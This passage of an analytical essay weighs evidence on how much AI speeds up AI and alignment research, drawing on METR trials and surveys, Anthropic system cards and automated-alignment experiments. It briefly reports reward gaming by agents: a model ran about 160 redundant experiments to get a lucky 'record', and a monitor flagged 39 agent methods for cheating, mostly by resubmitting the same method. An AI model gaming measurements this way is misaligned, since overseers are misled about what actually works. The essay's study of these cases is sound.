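Both later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks the real speedup was probably higher, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from AI were missing from the data. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection problem worse.

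One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 1.9. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured speedup is 1.

Developers also found it harder to say how long a task had taken them, because they often did something unrelated while an agent ran. As people get better at using these waits for other projects, the time spent on a single task becomes a worse measure of how much they get done.

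METR has proposed shorter, more intensive trials with better pay, or a return to tasks that the experimenters choose. But even a perfect trial of this kind would provide little evidence about a whole research project. The developers had already decided what to work on before timing began, so the trial excluded most of the work of framing a research problem. It measured the combined effect of faster execution and time spent checking, on tasks of about two hours.

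### What people report about themselves

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff for the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. They reported an average productivity gain of 152%, or about 2.5 times their productivity without the model, but answers ranged from 30% to 700%. If only one person answered 700%, leaving that answer out would lower the average to 115%.

The figure of four that Greenblatt disputed comes from a larger poll. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the question was about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude charts and side projects that people make only because AI makes them quick. Anthropic still thinks the true figure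 was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and it cites METR's finding that developers overestimate their gains.

If the median answer is literally true, and people judge at their old pace and do the same mix of work, the human share h can be at most 0.25. For a project like the flattery one, where h is 0.3, to match that answer, AI would also have to speed up judgment, or the researchers would have to replace some judgment with extra execution.

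Greenblatt objected in a post for Redwood Research before Anthropic published this explanation. He also complained that the public didn't know what question people had been asked or how long they had spent on it. If serial labour acceleration were really fourfold, he would expect AI to automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four. He suspected that well-informed Anthropic employees believed the figure was closer to 1.5. His own guess, in which he had low confidence, was 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone. For the flattery project, a speedup of 1.55 would mean that AI had made execution only about twice as fast.

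He wanted Anthropic to survey employees who had thought about and understood the different measures of uplift, even if the sample was not representative. The later explanation resolves part of his complaint, but "output" could still mean several things.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, between February and April 2026. It asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more useful work people produced with AI). The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this gap because the speed figure includes low-value extra work. It considers value more relevant to research progress, but harder for people to estimate.

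One version of the value question asked how long it would take to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, a team would have to hire. These correspond roughly to serial and parallel labour acceleration. METR expected the second version to produce higher numbers, but the answers showed no clear difference, so survey respondents may not distinguish well between the two measures.

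There are other reasons to treat the survey's estimates with caution. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten or more. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group it compared. They may be more realistic because they know about the 2025 trial, or they may be overcorrecting.

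Asked the same question about each year, the median respondent estimated a value gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. The first estimate is close to the speedup of 1.25 that developers in the trial believed they had, which was about 1.5 times their measured speedup of 0.84. If people were still overestimating by that factor in 2026, the median value gain of 2 would be 1.3, the speed gain of 3 would be 2, and the fourfold gain at Anthropic would be 2.7. Nobody knows whether the error has stayed the same, and different people answered each time. But this rough correction puts most of the self-reports between Greenblatt's guess and Kwa's estimate of 2.5 from code output, or not far outside that range.

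### Company-wide figures

If AI were making research much faster, an AI company using it should progress faster overall. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview concludes that AI had not dramatically accelerated the company's research and development. It defines dramatic acceleration roughly as fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic's system cards up to September 2026 likewise attributed no sustained doubling of progress to AI.

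The absence of a doubling in progress is weaker evidence against a large labour speedup than it sounds. Anthropic says that doubling each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling progress. In Greenblatt's model, even a real fourfold serial labour acceleration would make AI progress only 1.75 times faster. Staff could therefore be 1.5 times or four times as productive without progress having doubled.

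Deciding how much progress to attribute to AI assistance also took judgment. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI research assistance. It was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model. One of its arguments was that any acceleration would have come from the previous models that helped build Mythos Preview, not from Mythos Preview itself. Greenblatt thought this was backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger model should cause a larger one.

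Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on daily experience with the model. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Staff said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, at research taste, and at verifying its own claims.

The card gives examples of how this affects users. In one session, the model wrote a technical tutorial, and the user caught four errors in it despite having asked the model twice to check its facts. In another, the model finished optimizing a piece of code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Someone who didn't read the log might have believed that the last "record" was an improvement.

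In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people spent no time on that 26% and the rest of their work stayed the same, they could do the same work 1.35 times as fast. The actual gain could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower if people spend a lot of time supervising or if some of the work Claude leads would not have been worth doing by hand.

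OpenAI's figures relate more directly to how much time supervision takes. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. How much this adds to c depends on how long each intervention takes. If each task replaces six hours of human work and half of the tasks need help, the flattery project's 700 hours of execution would require about 58 interventions. These would take about 15 hours in total at 15 minutes each, or 58 hours at an hour each. People also have to deal with failed tasks, which this figure excludes.

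### Speed and judgment at Anthropic

*When AI builds itself* gives two examples of the execution speedup s. One employee said that people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before. In the other example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally have taken two to three days, so Claude was 8 to 12 times faster, assuming eight-hour days. Companies tend to publish their successes, so these examples show that s can reach about ten on some tasks, but not that it usually does.

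As execution has become faster, Anthropic has found that human code review is a new bottleneck, which it attributes to Amdahl's law. An AI reviewer now reads proposed changes before anyone adds them to the shared code. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's website.

Anthropic has also compared the judgment of its models with that of its researchers. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the session up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. It preferred Mythos Preview's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier.

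But the researcher had chosen poorly in all of these cases. In a second set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If all decisions were of these two kinds, more than two thirds of a researcher's own choices would have to be poor for her to do better by always following the model. It would help most to know which choices those are, and she would have to identify them without hindsight.

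The test measures how good decisions are, not how long they take, so it doesn't give a value for the judgment speedup j. A good suggestion could save a researcher from spending days on a detour, but she might take as long as before to decide whether to trust it.

### Agents on alignment problems with a score

Anthropic has run two experiments in which AI agents worked on alignment problems with automatic scoring. The first, published in April 2026, tested whether agents could find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours for about $18,000. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, the agents put in ten times as many hours.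 The agents' methods did not transfer cleanly to full-size production models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes the second experiment, in which agents fixed ten known failures. A fix's score on each test is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's result and a perfect result, so raising a result from 60% to 80% scores 50%. Each failure has three to five tests, and their scores are combined with a geometric mean, so a fix scores zero overall if it fails to improve even one test. Fixes that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions don't count.

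The agents never saw the questions in these tests. To check whether the fixes worked more generally, Chen and colleagues also used another test, which the agents knew nothing about, and Petri, a tool in which an AI acts out scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test or revise it. On all seven failures, the agents' best fix scored higher than the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

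Chen and colleagues do not consider this a direct comparison. The agents could learn from their own results, and their final score is the best of about 150 attempts, so it reflects some luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's abilities. People normally discover and fix this kind of problem when they can run an experiment.

It also doesn't show that agents are faster, since they needed 6.4 hours to overtake ideas that people had developed in up to eight hours. But the agents were much cheaper. At $4 an hour each, five agents would cost about $130 for 6.4 hours, excluding computing power for the experiments, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher's time. The agents could also keep working for two days, on many failures at once.

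One of the ten failures is sycophancy, so the flattery project has a close real counterpart. If agents did its 700 hours of execution in 48 hours, the maximum length of these runs, execution would be almost 15 times faster. But the whole project would be only 2.9 times faster, because the researchers would still spend 300 hours on judgment. They could save some of those hours by using existing tests. However, Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth, so researchers worried about excessive praise would need a different definition and different tests.

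In a follow-up, agents based on the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, they raised its score on the Petri audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures the agents were trying to fix, so the result doesn't show that 60 hours of agent work can replace most alignment training.

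Agents' work still needs checking even when it can be scored. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a better result by chance, much as Mythos Preview did with its 160 experiments. None of the cheating affected the reported fixes, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

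They also expect harder problems to go more slowly. The agents could make so many attempts because each took about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A fix for a failure that appears only after an AI has worked for days would take much longer to test, however quickly agents could propose it.

### The same model without a score

The agents that fixed the ten failures used Claude Opus 4.8. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the same model on problems that had no automatic score, and it did badly. The problems were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write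 a paper on each question, and the original authors then reviewed the papers.

Both authors rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had polled beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

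The agents' initial ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, concluded that the problem couldn't be solved, and wrote that up with 110 hours left before the original deadline. Both agents used less than half of their budgets for model use.

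The agents also had AI critics. Their own reviewer rejected every draft and noticed many of the weaknesses that the human experts later pointed out. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the criticism was of little use because the agents lacked the judgment to see which points mattered. They added caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell how good the critics were, because there was no good paper for them to accept.

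Two projects are a very small sample. An agent that succeeded half the time would fail both projects in a quarter of such experiments. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and some organizers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. But the organizers found similar problems when they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they planned to test newer models.

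The experiment tested agents working alone, so the rejections don't show that human-directed assistance is slow. A researcher directing the persona project could have looked at it after five hours and told the agent to keep exploring. The rejections do show that the project still needed the judgment steps, and that a few minutes of human judgment at the right moment may help more than another day of agent work.

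### Which quantities the evidence informs

None of these studies timed alignment researchers with and without AI. METR's trials and the surveys concern the overall speedup S, but for programmers and technical workers in general. The evidence on the quantities in the formula is uneven:

| Quantity | Most relevant evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human share (h) | Kirgis and colleagues and *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* show which steps agents could not do or did not have to do | How many hours people spend on those steps |
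| Judgment speedup (j) | Anthropic's comparison of next steps | How long people take to decide with AI advice |
| Execution speedup (s) | Examples from Anthropic of about 10 | The average over all execution, including failures |
| Checking cost (c) | About 0.11 for review alone, from Becker and colleagues, and OpenAI's intervention rate | Time spent on instructions, and the cost with current agents |
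| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | None of these studies | Everything except what Kwa infers from the amount of code |

The human share would be the easiest gap to fill. METR asked its respondents how they divided their working time between activities, but has not yet analysed the answers in detail. These answers may be hard to use, because by far the most common sign of bad data was shares of working time that added up to at least 150%.
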